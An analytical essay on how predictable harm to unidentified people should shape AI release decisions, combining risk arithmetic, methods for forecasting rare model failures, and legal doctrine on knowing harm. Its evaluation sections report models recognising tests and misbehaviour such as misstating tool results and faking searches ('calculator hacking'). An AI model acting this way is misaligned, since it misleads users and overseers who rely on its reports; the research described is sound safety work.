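# How harm to unknown people should shape AI release decisions

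## Why harm to unknown people becomes near certain at scale

A company that offers an AI system to the public can often predict that the system will injure some people, even though it cannot know beforehand who they will be. For example, a chatbot will give someone the wrong dose of a medicine, or a driverless car will hit a pedestrian. Such mistakes may be very rare, even rarer than the same mistakes by nurses and human drivers, but with enough use an injury becomes nearly certain.

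Other industries have long been in this position. *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) describes a 1963 dissertation by the economist Jack Carlson, who noted that building certain dams killed more people than anyone expected their flood control to save. The authorities went ahead, apparently because they thought the electricity and irrigated land were worth it. Most people accept decisions of this kind in some form, since the alternative is to have no dams, vaccines or cars. It is harder to say why these decisions are acceptable, and whether the same reasons apply to a developer that has calculated and recorded how many failures to expect, based on its system's measured failure rate and expected use.

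### Identified and statistical victims

The usual way to discuss this is to distinguish an individual life from a statistical one, as the economist Thomas Schelling did in *The life you save may be your own* (1968). In his hypothetical example, a six-year-old girl needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will keep her alive until Christmas, and strangers flood the post office with small change for her. But when a report says that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise very slightly, Schelling wrote, "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks." *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"* (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) adds the real case of Jessica McClure, a toddler who was trapped in a well for 58 hours in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 in donations.

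An *identified victim* is a particular person who the decision maker knows, when making the decision, will be harmed. A *statistical victim* is a real person who will be harmed but whom nobody can identify at that time. The same man can be a statistical victim in March, when a company releases its system, and be known by name in October, after the system has harmed him.

People disagree about whether a statistical victim is a person. In *The Rights of Statistical People*, the legal scholar Heinzerling (2000) found two meanings of "statistical life" in the literature on regulation. One is a life that someone in a population will probably lose, given the probabilities of death across it, though we don't know who that will be and may not know even after the death. The other is only a sum of small risks spread over many people, rather than a life. Heinzerling argues that analysts who profess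 the "sum of risks" view don't stick to it, because they adjust their figures for the years of life saved, which treats what they are counting as a life. A simpler reason to think of statistical victims as people is that, if the forecast is right, some of them will be in hospital by the end of the year.

According to Banzhaf, Schelling looked at a public policy from the position of each person it affects. In a city of a million people, a cut in air pollution that lowers everyone's risk of early death by one in 500,000 would be expected to prevent two deaths. For each resident, the risk falls by 0.0002 percentage points, and people routinely trade risks that small against money and convenience without much worry. Both descriptions of the policy are accurate. Much of the disagreement about releasing dangerous but useful products is about which description the decision maker should use.

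### From a small risk to a near certainty

Suppose each use of a system has a probability *p* of seriously harming someone, and suppose the uses are independent, meaning that a failure in one makes a failure in another neither more nor less likely. A single use passes without harm with probability 1 − *p*. All of *n* uses do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one harm is whatever remains:

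1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*)

The approximation holds because, for small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*. It is useful because it leaves only one number to track, the product *np*, which is also the average number of harms. If each harm falls on a different person, *np* is the *expected toll*, the forecast average number of people that a release will harm over a stated period.

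Here is what happens with a risk of one in ten million per use.

| Uses | Expected toll | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 100 | indistinguishable from 100% |

At a billion uses, the chance that nobody is harmed is e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44. The chance that at least one person is harmed reaches 50% at roughly 7 million uses and 95% at 30 million. The risk per use is the same in every row of the table.

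A developer in the bottom row can also foresee roughly how many people it will injure, though not which people. Counts of rare independent events follow a Poisson distribution, and when the average is as high as 100, they cluster around it. The actual number will be between 80 and 120 about 19 times in 20.

The top row shows how easily testing can miss the failure. A trial of a thousand uses has one chance in ten thousand of turning it up even once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about real models, which can look safe in a small beta test and still produce dangerous output somewhere in billions of requests.

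The table assumes that *p* is known and that the uses are independent, but in practice a developer often can't rely on either assumption. Suppose its engineers think there is a one-in-ten chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would harm someone once in every million uses, and that without the flaw the model would harm nobody. The average risk per use is still one in ten million, so the expected number of people harmed over a billion uses is still 100. But the chance of any harm is now only about 10%, and if the flaw exists, around 1,000 people will be harmed. An expected toll of 100 can therefore mean "almost certainly about a hundred people" or "probably nobody, possibly a thousand", and only in the first case can a developer say it *knows* the release will hurt someone. Anyone arguing from near certainty has to check which case applies. It will often be the first for a very widely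 used product whose maker has observed its failure rate.

(One in ten million is a round number for illustration. Published figures on how much people use these systems, and how often they fail, allow rough estimates of the real thing.)

### Who bears the risk

We can't work out the *individual risk*, the chance that a given person is harmed over a stated period, from the expected toll alone. Suppose the billion uses happen in a year and come from ten million people, each using the system a hundred times, and that only users are in danger. Each user then faces a risk of about one in 100,000 for the year, and the expected toll is 100 serious injuries. If the company doubles its user base and people's habits stay the same, the toll doubles but the individual risk doesn't change. The company could then truthfully tell each customer that the product is very safe for them, even though it expects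 200 serious injuries. Pedestrians and other bystanders complicate the calculation because they bear a risk from a product they never chose.

Individual risk can also vary enormously while the toll stays fixed. Compare two activities:

- Ten people each face a 90% chance of serious harm.
- A thousand people each face a 0.9% chance of serious harm.

The expected number of injuries is nine in both cases. If the risks are independent, someone is also nearly certain to be hurt in both. The chance that everyone escapes is one in ten billion for the group of ten and about one in 8,400 for the group of a thousand. Yet most people would call it monstrous to expose the ten to their risk, and would want to know more before judging the activity that endangers the thousand. The cases differ in that each of the ten should expect to be injured, while each of the thousand should expect to be fine. The expected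 number of injuries and the near certainty of harm can't explain the different reactions, because both cases share them. The ten face *concentrated risk*, which is a high chance of harm falling on one person or a small group, as opposed to a small chance spread over many.

Jenni and Loewenstein suggest that statistical and identified victims are the two ends of one scale of risk concentration, which runs from low risks spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. In their example, 120 people who will die in a plane crash at some point this year are 120 out of the millions who fly, but once the plane has crashed they are 120 out of the 120 on board.

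This picture is helpful, but it conflates how concentrated a risk is with whether anyone can identify the people who bear it. A risk can be concentrated on people whom nobody can identify. Jenni and Loewenstein themselves compare a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population with one that puts everyone at a one-in-ten risk of death. They doubt that it makes sense to treat the two differently, and they note that one can define a reference group of almost any size for almost any hazard.

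An AI system could easily present the same puzzle. Suppose that the hundred people whom a chatbot injures in a year all come from a group of a thousand users with an uncommon heart condition who ask it about their medication. The risk is one in 100,000 when averaged over ten million users, but one in ten within the group. If neither the developer nor the users can tell who has the condition, the average is the best available estimate of each user's risk. If the developer can tell, or could easily find a way to, then quoting the average hides a group of people in serious danger whom it might have warned. How concentrated a risk is therefore depends partly on what the developer knows and partly on what it has bothered to find out. Even if the developer can identify the thousand users, the victims are still statistical, because it doesn't know which hundred of them will be hurt.

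### The decisions, and who makes them

"Release" can mean several different decisions, which affect *n* differently. At first release, a developer puts a new system in front of people outside the company, perhaps only a few thousand. Expanding to more users, a new country or a new kind of task moves the product down the rows of the table, though this can feel like a purely commercial decision because the model hasn't changed. Continuing to operate a system is also a decision, although it is easy to make by default. Each month of service adds to the harm and also provides evidence about whether the original estimate was right. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with the right hardware can use to run it, the developer no longer controls how much people use the model or whether they remove its safeguards, and can't take the copies back.

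At the large companies, a handful of people make these decisions. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and, based on it, what to deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond a stated baseline (here, the risk other developers' systems already pose), the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. The policy also calls for the company to publish a report every three to six months on its models' risks and its decisions about continuing to deploy them, and it requires outside review in some circumstances.

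Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. A companion post, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes the group as advising on whether a model is "safe enough to deploy". OpenAI (2026) still treats the framework as the foundation of its approach, alongside newer legal requirements in California and the European Union.

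Both companies wrote these documents with the most severe dangers in mind, such as help with biological weapons. Individual injuries that occur steadily in small numbers are a different kind of problem, and the phrase "safe enough" doesn't define how many would be too many.

### The people a release saves

So far this section has counted only the harm a system does. A system that gives some people bad medical advice may also send others to the emergency room in time, and a driverless car that hits one pedestrian may have replaced a human driver who would have hit two. The people saved are usually statistical victims too, of accidents and illnesses that would otherwise have happened, and they tend never to be identified. A woman who crosses the road safely will never learn that a more distracted driver would have killed her, whereas the family of a pedestrian hit by the car will know what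 happened, and newspapers will report it.

Jenni and Loewenstein give an example of this imbalance from the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement in the 1990s. Opponents could point to particular workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could only talk about additional jobs that unidentified people would presumably get. The imbalance doesn't show which side had the better numbers, and it can mislead in either direction. A developer under pressure from one terrible case may withdraw a product that was saving lives on balance, or may dismiss real injuries by citing unnamed beneficiaries whom nobody has counted.

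A developer that has done this arithmetic has what we can call *statistical knowledge*, meaning it knows that its activity will very probably harm someone, but not whom. It lacks *individualized knowledge*, which is knowing that its activity will very probably harm a particular person. Courts and legislatures have their own definitions of knowing harm, and moral philosophers disagree about whether the difference between these two kinds of knowledge matters at all. The answer affects how a developer should set its *release threshold*, the criterion it fixes in advance and requires a system to meet before release, before expansion and for as long as it keeps running. Does foreseeing the harm make the developer a knowing cause of it, and what should follow for the threshold in either case?

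## Estimating how many people a release will harm

A developer can usually predict how many times a new system will be used from the use of its existing products. The chance that one use harms somebody is much harder to estimate, because a test can show that a system gave a dangerous answer but not whether the answer would have hurt anyone. Evaluators therefore have to estimate separately how often the system will fail in real use and how often a failure will injure someone, and almost all the published work is about failures.

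### What a clean test can show

Suppose evaluators draw *m* questions at random from the ones users will ask, and the system never fails on them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*m*. By convention, evaluators discard any failure rate that would have produced the clean run less than 5% of the time. That leaves a ceiling on *p*:

(1 − *p*)^*m* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*m* ≈ 3/*m*

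If a system passes a thousand tests without a failure, an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about three times in a thousand. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Over a billion uses, that rate could still mean three million failures. Lowering the bound to one in ten million takes 30 million tests without a failure, and even then the evaluator can't rule out a hundred failures in a billion uses.

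The ceiling applies to the average over all questions, and the failure rate for an individual question can be far higher. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, put 5,694 safety-test prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, first five times each and then 150 times each. The overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. But of the 4,923 prompts that drew only safe answers in five tries, 790 (16%) drew at least one unsafe answer in the longer run. This is to be expected, because five safe answers to a prompt show only that it fails less than about 45% of the time.

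An estimate of how many people will be harmed depends on the overall rate of unsafe answers. Trying many prompts a few times each measured that rate well here because unsafe answers were common. When failures are so rare that the whole test contains none, the evaluator needs another source of information.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a question produces an unwanted behavior its *elicitation probability*. For some behaviors, they can calculate it from the model's word probabilities, so a test can show how likely the behavior was even if it never occurred.

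The method takes the questions that came closest and estimates from them how much closer the worst question in a much larger set would come. It has three steps.

1. Convert each question's elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*, where *S*(ψ) is the fraction of questions scoring above ψ. The slope *a* is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
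3. Set *S* to 1/*n* and solve for the score that only one question in *n* exceeds: *Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. Converting back gives an elicitation probability of exp(−exp(−*Q*(*n*))).

(The formula as Jones and colleagues print it has the wrong sign on *b*. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the form above.)

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. It means that −ln *p* for the worst question shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose the worst question in a hundred has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in a thousand has one in ten thousand. Then −ln *p* has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Going from a thousand questions to a million divides it by 1.5 three more times, which gives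 2.7. The worst question in a million should therefore produce the behavior about 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the worst question in the thousand-question test.

Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with questions meant to draw out instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 questions to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution. They also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole set would fail, which is closer to a toll. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20 when made from 1,000 questions.

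These are good results for predicting events that no one has yet seen, but a factor of 20 is the difference between five injuries and a hundred. The experiments also stopped at a few hundred thousand questions, far short of a billion, and mostly measured the probability of one fixed dangerous sentence per substance. A model can word the same instructions in many other ways, and measuring how often it gives them requires generating many answers and having a judge read them.

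Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make this cheaper with importance sampling, an old technique for measuring rare events. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more readily, collect answers from the altered version, and then correct for having loaded the dice. If the altered model is a thousand times likelier than the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. For *k* answers *x*, the estimate is

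(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

where *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give to the answer. The results agreed with brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to measure a failure rate near one in ten thousand.

Angell and colleagues also used brute-force sampling to show how much a single try can miss. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it responded once, using its most likely words. Given 10,000 tries at each request, it answered 74% of them harmfully at least once. Wording also mattered. Another model, Phi-4, had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the worst of 25 paraphrases. A test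 that uses one phrasing of each question can therefore be off by several orders of magnitude in estimating how often users will get harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial systems.

### Failures that no test contained

Extrapolation assumes that the worst questions in real use are more extreme versions of the worst questions in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a case where they are a different kind of question. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a chatbot likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion real uses will contain about a hundred. The line fitted to the test describes the ordinary prompts well but gives no information about the rare ones.

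This seems to happen with real users. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were underestimates. That may be because the usual way of fitting the line tends to push forecasts a little too high. An evaluator shouldn't treat that tendency as a safety margin, because a single missing kind of question can outweigh it.

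Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its worst cases fall near the line. On toxic WildChat prompts outside the training set, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about three. But the training needs examples of the rare kind of prompt, so it can't help with a kind nobody has thought of.

### Replaying real conversations

The best protection against an unrepresentative test is to use questions people really ask, which a company with an existing product has in abundance. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model checks that reply for 20 categories of misbehavior, from unsafe help with self-harm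 to lying about the use of tools. The share of replies it flags is the forecast for the released model. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations that ChatGPT users had with four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. All of these users had let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. For GPT-5.4, the team finalized its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although it had improved the simulation after the model came out. It made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

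Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to distinguish tests from real use, it identified at least 98.9% of conventional tests. According to a companion post, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the same model classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

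Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's forecasts with OpenAI's existing method, a set of difficult prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Only some categories have such a set, and in those the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The gap is much smaller when small changes are included, with 20 of 27 correct for the simulation and 16 for the difficult prompts.

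Across 60 pairs of a category and a release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Copying the previous model's rates would probably also give a high correlation, because some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others and the changes from one model to the next are mostly small compared with that spread. When Williams and colleagues compared their GPT-5.4 forecasts with this simpler method, the simulation was closer to the actual rates in 11 of 20 categories and no better overall (*p* = 0.66). It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially and in 3 of the 9 whose rates didn't, but an evaluator can't know beforehand which categories will change.

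The table gives some of the results, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
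| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The top row shows the method at its best, since it caught a threefold rise that copying the old rate would have missed. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast. It seems unlikely to injure many people, but the threefold miss on emotional reliance is more worrying. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one. They calculate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

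The median error was a factor of 1.5, and OpenAI says replaying conversations can't measure behavior rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure slightly rarer than that would still happen almost 5,000 times in a billion messages. So the method works for fairly common failures, but evaluators still need tail forecasts and deliberate attacks for rarer ones.

OpenAI has since used the method in a real launch. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that unacceptable replies on mental health will fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of turns with the new model. The rate for GPT-5.4 in the table is about 0.005%, so either the later models are worse or the measurement has changed. The card reports large changes to the simulation, which also prevented OpenAI from checking its published forecasts for GPT-5.5. A developer that keeps changing its measurements can't build the track record people need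 to judge how much to trust its next forecast.

Outside evaluators can try a weaker version of this method with public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations instead of recent private ones, the average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That seems quite good, given that the conversations date from 2023 and 2024.

### From a bad answer to an injured person

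All these methods count bad answers. Most bad answers hurt nobody, because the user ignores them, checks them or was only curious. To get from answers to injuries, an evaluator can multiply along a chain:

expected toll = *U* × *e* × *f* × *r* × (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

- *U* is the number of uses in the period.
- *e* is exposure, the share of uses in which this kind of harm could arise at all.
- *f* is the failure rate within those uses.
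- *r* is reliance, the chance that the person acts on the bad answer.
- *h*₁ is the chance of injury for someone who acts on it, and *h*₀ is the chance that the same person would have come to the same harm without the system.

The last term matters a great deal for a chatbot that talks to people in crisis, since some of them would have hurt themselves anyway. People the system helps need a separate count, because subtracting them from the people it harms could hide a large number of injuries. The formula also assumes that each failure reaches a different person, so it overcounts the people harmed if one user gets twenty bad answers.

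OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives unusually detailed figures on exposure, estimating the percentage of users who show signs of serious distress in a given week. The newsletter Platformer converted the percentages into numbers of people, using ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
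|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

(The groups overlap, and the message figure for suicide also includes vaguer signs of suicidal thoughts.)

The third column counts people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT. Any population of 800 million includes many people in distress, so the column should not be read as a count of victims. The figures are also unreliable as measures of exposure. A detector might catch 99% of messages with signs of psychosis and wrongly flag only one ordinary message in a thousand. If the true share of such messages is one in 10,000, about ten of every eleven messages it flags will still be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its estimates may change materially.

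The October 2025 post says that an update to the model cut the rate of replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by about 65% for mental health and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Readers can't turn these reductions into a number of bad replies, because the post doesn't give the rate before the update. It does give scores on deliberately hard tests, such as 91% for suicide and self-harm, but says that error rates on those tests don't represent ordinary use. Experts who judged the replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

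Williams and colleagues filled part of this gap the following year. Their rate of 3.7 unsafe replies on self-harm per 100,000 comes to about 37,000 per billion, if the users in their sample are typical. This rate is a share of all replies, so it already combines *e* and *f*. Multiplying it by the 0.05% of messages with suicidal signs would count exposure twice and make the estimate 2,000 times too low.

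None of these sources gives figures for how many users acted on an unsafe reply, how many of those came to harm, or how many would have come to harm anyway. OpenAI's later updates don't either. *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts weekly users above 900 million and reports that lawyers plan to file more lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, but gives no new prevalence figures. Lawsuits and incident databases can reveal individual injuries but not how many went unreported. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) again gives only relative gains on internal tests. It adds that some dangers become visible only across several separate conversations, which is a problem for any method that grades one reply at a time.

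### Turning the chain into a range

With so much missing, a single number would be misleading. To illustrate the arithmetic, if one person in ten acted on an unsafe self-harm reply, and one in a hundred of those suffered an injury they would otherwise have avoided, 37,000 unsafe replies would cause 37 injuries. Nobody has measured either fraction, so an honest evaluator would give a wide range for both.

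The count of unsafe replies is also uncertain. Williams and colleagues found a rate of 3.7 per 100,000, which is only about 26 replies in the roughly 700,000 conversations they sampled from GPT-5.4. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere between about 24,000 and 54,000 per billion because of chance alone. The automatic grader also makes mistakes. Broadwater and Broadwater checked theirs on 200 answers, and it agreed with a human on 80% of them. Suppose the count of unsafe replies could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the reliance figure by a factor of 5 and the injury figure by a factor of 10, each with 95% confidence.

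If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the right way to combine the three factors is to take the logarithm of each, square the logarithms, add them up, take the square root and convert the result back from a logarithm. This gives a factor of about 20, or a range of roughly 2 to 750 injuries around the middle estimate of 37. Multiplying the three factors would give 150, but the error would be that large only if every guess were badly wrong in the same direction.

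The expected toll is an average, about 120, which is more than three times the middle estimate of 37. The average is higher because the range stretches much further upward than downward. An evaluator who reports only the middle estimate leaves out most of the expected harm. It is better to give the middle estimate, the average and the range together, with the period and number of uses they cover.

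A range like this covers only failures that somebody has observed or can extrapolate to. The evaluator should separately give a rough probability that there is a flaw no test revealed, and estimate how many people it would harm. For example, the evaluator might report "about 120 injuries, plus a 5% chance of a flaw that would injure thousands".

The same arithmetic shows that research on reliance and injury would help most, because they are by far the most uncertain parts of the estimate. If OpenAI could measure its unsafe replies perfectly, the range would shrink only from 2–750 to about 2–610. Cutting the uncertainty about injury from a factor of 10 to a factor of 3 would instead shrink the original range to about 4–350. The failure rate gets nearly all the attention because developers can measure it from their own records.

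The numbers behind an estimate of harm are hard to determine. A developer could release a model in some regions later than in others and compare injuries, but a few dozen extra cases would be impossible to detect among the injuries that hundreds of millions of people suffer anyway. How often users act on the model's advice looks easier to measure, since a company could ask consenting users a week later what they did with it.

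## Whether the law treats a predicted toll as knowing harm

A developer that forecasts a hundred injuries and releases its system anyway would probably not count as having harmed people knowingly in the legal sense. Courts rarely treat those who run a useful activity as knowing or intentional wrongdoers just because they could predict that it would hurt someone, as long as the risk to each person was small. But the wording of the main legal definitions doesn't clearly support this, and scholars disagree about whether the courts are right. The developer could still be found reckless or negligent, and the size of the release can count against it on those questions.

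### Four states of mind

The usual starting point in the United States is the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, published it in 1962 as a template for criminal statutes, and many states have drawn on it. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Mens Rea* reprints in full, defines four levels of culpability. The table shows how they apply to someone who causes a death. Its last column follows *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference* (Simons, 2014).

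| Level | State of mind about the death | Usual crime |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person is trying to bring it about | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is practically certain | Murder |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Involuntary manslaughter |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, but isn't | Negligent homicide |

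For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

The Code's definition of knowledge does not mention a particular victim, and the result required for homicide is the death of any human being. If a developer forecasts a hundred deaths from a well-measured failure rate, at least one death is as practically certain as anything a prosecutor has to prove. A forecast based on a possible hidden flaw is much weaker, but the Code's text seems to cover a mature product with a long record of failures.

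Treating a forecast of deaths as knowledge would matter a great deal, because recklessness and negligence require an *unjustifiable* risk and knowledge doesn't. Someone who builds a hospital at a small risk to the construction workers isn't reckless, since the risk is worth taking. But under the Code, proof of knowledge also counts as proof of recklessness. If a forecast of deaths amounted to knowledge, the hospital builder, like every railway and drug company, would have the state of mind for murder from the day work began, and would have to rely on a general defense such as necessity, the claim that breaking the law prevented a greater evil. Much of the dispute about statistical knowledge is about whether people who run risky but worthwhile activities should have to defend themselves in this way.

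### Intent in tort law and in other countries

Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, addresses the same problem more explicitly. The American Law Institute also publishes restatements, which are influential summaries of judge-made law. Under section 1 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a person intends a consequence if they act in order to produce it, or act knowing that it is substantially certain to result. Comment e, an official note to that section, limits the "substantial certainty" test to cases where the harm will fall on a particular victim or on someone in "a small class of potential victims within a localized area." A landowner who commissions a high-rise can confidently predict that workers will be seriously injured. A railway can predict the same about members of the public, and a knife manufacturer about cooks. According to the comment, none of them intends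 those injuries. The Institute's newer volume on intentional torts, for which Simons was the lead drafter, keeps the two-part definition of intent.

Comment e gives little argument for the limit beyond the observation that the test becomes less persuasive as the victims become harder to identify, the period longer and the chain of causes more complex. One practical reason for the limit is that standard business liability insurance in the United States excludes injuries that the policyholder expected or intended. If a forecast counted as intent, the companies that measured their risks most carefully could lose their coverage for those risks.

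Some courts define knowing harm more narrowly than the restatement does. Michigan lets injured workers sue an employer, instead of only claiming workers' compensation, if the employer knew that an injury was certain to occur. Its courts have held that odds can't establish this certainty, so it isn't enough to prove that a hazard will hurt one exposed worker in ten. That seems too lenient toward employers, since a workforce of fifty facing such a hazard is the kind of small, localized class that the restatement describes.

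In England, murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury. In the leading case, *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his baby son onto a hard surface, killing him. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that if a defendant wasn't aiming at death or serious injury, a jury may find intention only if that outcome was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and the defendant realized it. The trial judge had spoken of a "substantial risk", so the Lords replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Their test, like the Code's, doesn't mention particular victims. But under it a jury *may* find intention, and English lawyers still argue over whether a jury could decline to do so when both conditions are met. If so, a jury could spare a company that had a good reason for going ahead.

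Several civil-law countries recognize *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a harmful result as possible and accepts it. Simons describes it, for Germany and the Netherlands, as a kind of recklessness that deserves punishment comparable to that for purposeful or knowing harm, and calls "acceptance" a notoriously vague criterion. This category should worry developers more than the American and English tests do, because it can apply when harm is far from certain.

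Italian courts have considered whether an executive who foresees a risk of deaths can be guilty of intentional homicide. Managers at a ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin had put off spending on fire safety because the plant was due to close, and in December 2007 a fire there killed seven workers. In 2011 a trial court convicted the chief executive of the Italian subsidiary of intentional homicide because it found that he had accepted the risk of deaths. An appeal court reduced this to a form of manslaughter in 2013, and Italy's highest court agreed in 2014. The highest court reasoned that foreseeing a fire but trusting that it won't happen is different from accepting the deaths.

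One test the Italian judges discussed was whether the defendant would have gone ahead even if he had been certain of the result. For an AI release, the answer depends on whether "the result" means harm to some people or harm to a particular person. A developer with an expected toll of a hundred is certain that people will be harmed, and it goes ahead. But if it had known that a particular woman would take a fatal dose on its chatbot's advice, it would presumably have stopped the conversation, and it would presumably have stepped in for each of the other victims individually.

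### The tunnel builders

Simons's *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) is the most thorough defense of treating statistical knowledge more leniently than individualized knowledge. Part of the defense compares builders. A careful builder plans a long tunnel, takes every reasonable precaution, and can still predict from earlier projects that some workers will die, say three. A careless builder skimps on precautions and can predict more deaths, say five. A third builder learns during the work that one worker is trapped where the machinery is about to go, but carries on and crushes him because stopping would be expensive.

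The careful builder's project kills three people, and most of us wouldn't call that a crime. The builder who crushed the trapped worker killed one person and is a murderer. The number of deaths can't explain the difference, and neither can how sure each builder was that someone would die. The careless builder did wrong by skimping, and he is reckless if he noticed the danger and negligent if he didn't. But being sure that someone would die doesn't make him a murderer, because the careful builder was sure of it too.

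Simons treats a habitual speeder in much the same way. Someone who drives a little too fast to work every day for forty years has only a tiny chance of hurting anyone on a given morning, but a considerable chance over the whole period. Each trip is somewhat negligent, but it would be strange to say that the driver *knowingly* injures the cyclist he eventually hits. Simons's 2014 paper adds two examples. A driver who covers 700,000 miles in a lifetime can predict at least one faultless accident that damages someone's property, and Wal-Mart is so large that it can be statistically certain of employing thousands of undocumented workers however strictly it screens applicants. Simons thinks neither does these things knowingly.

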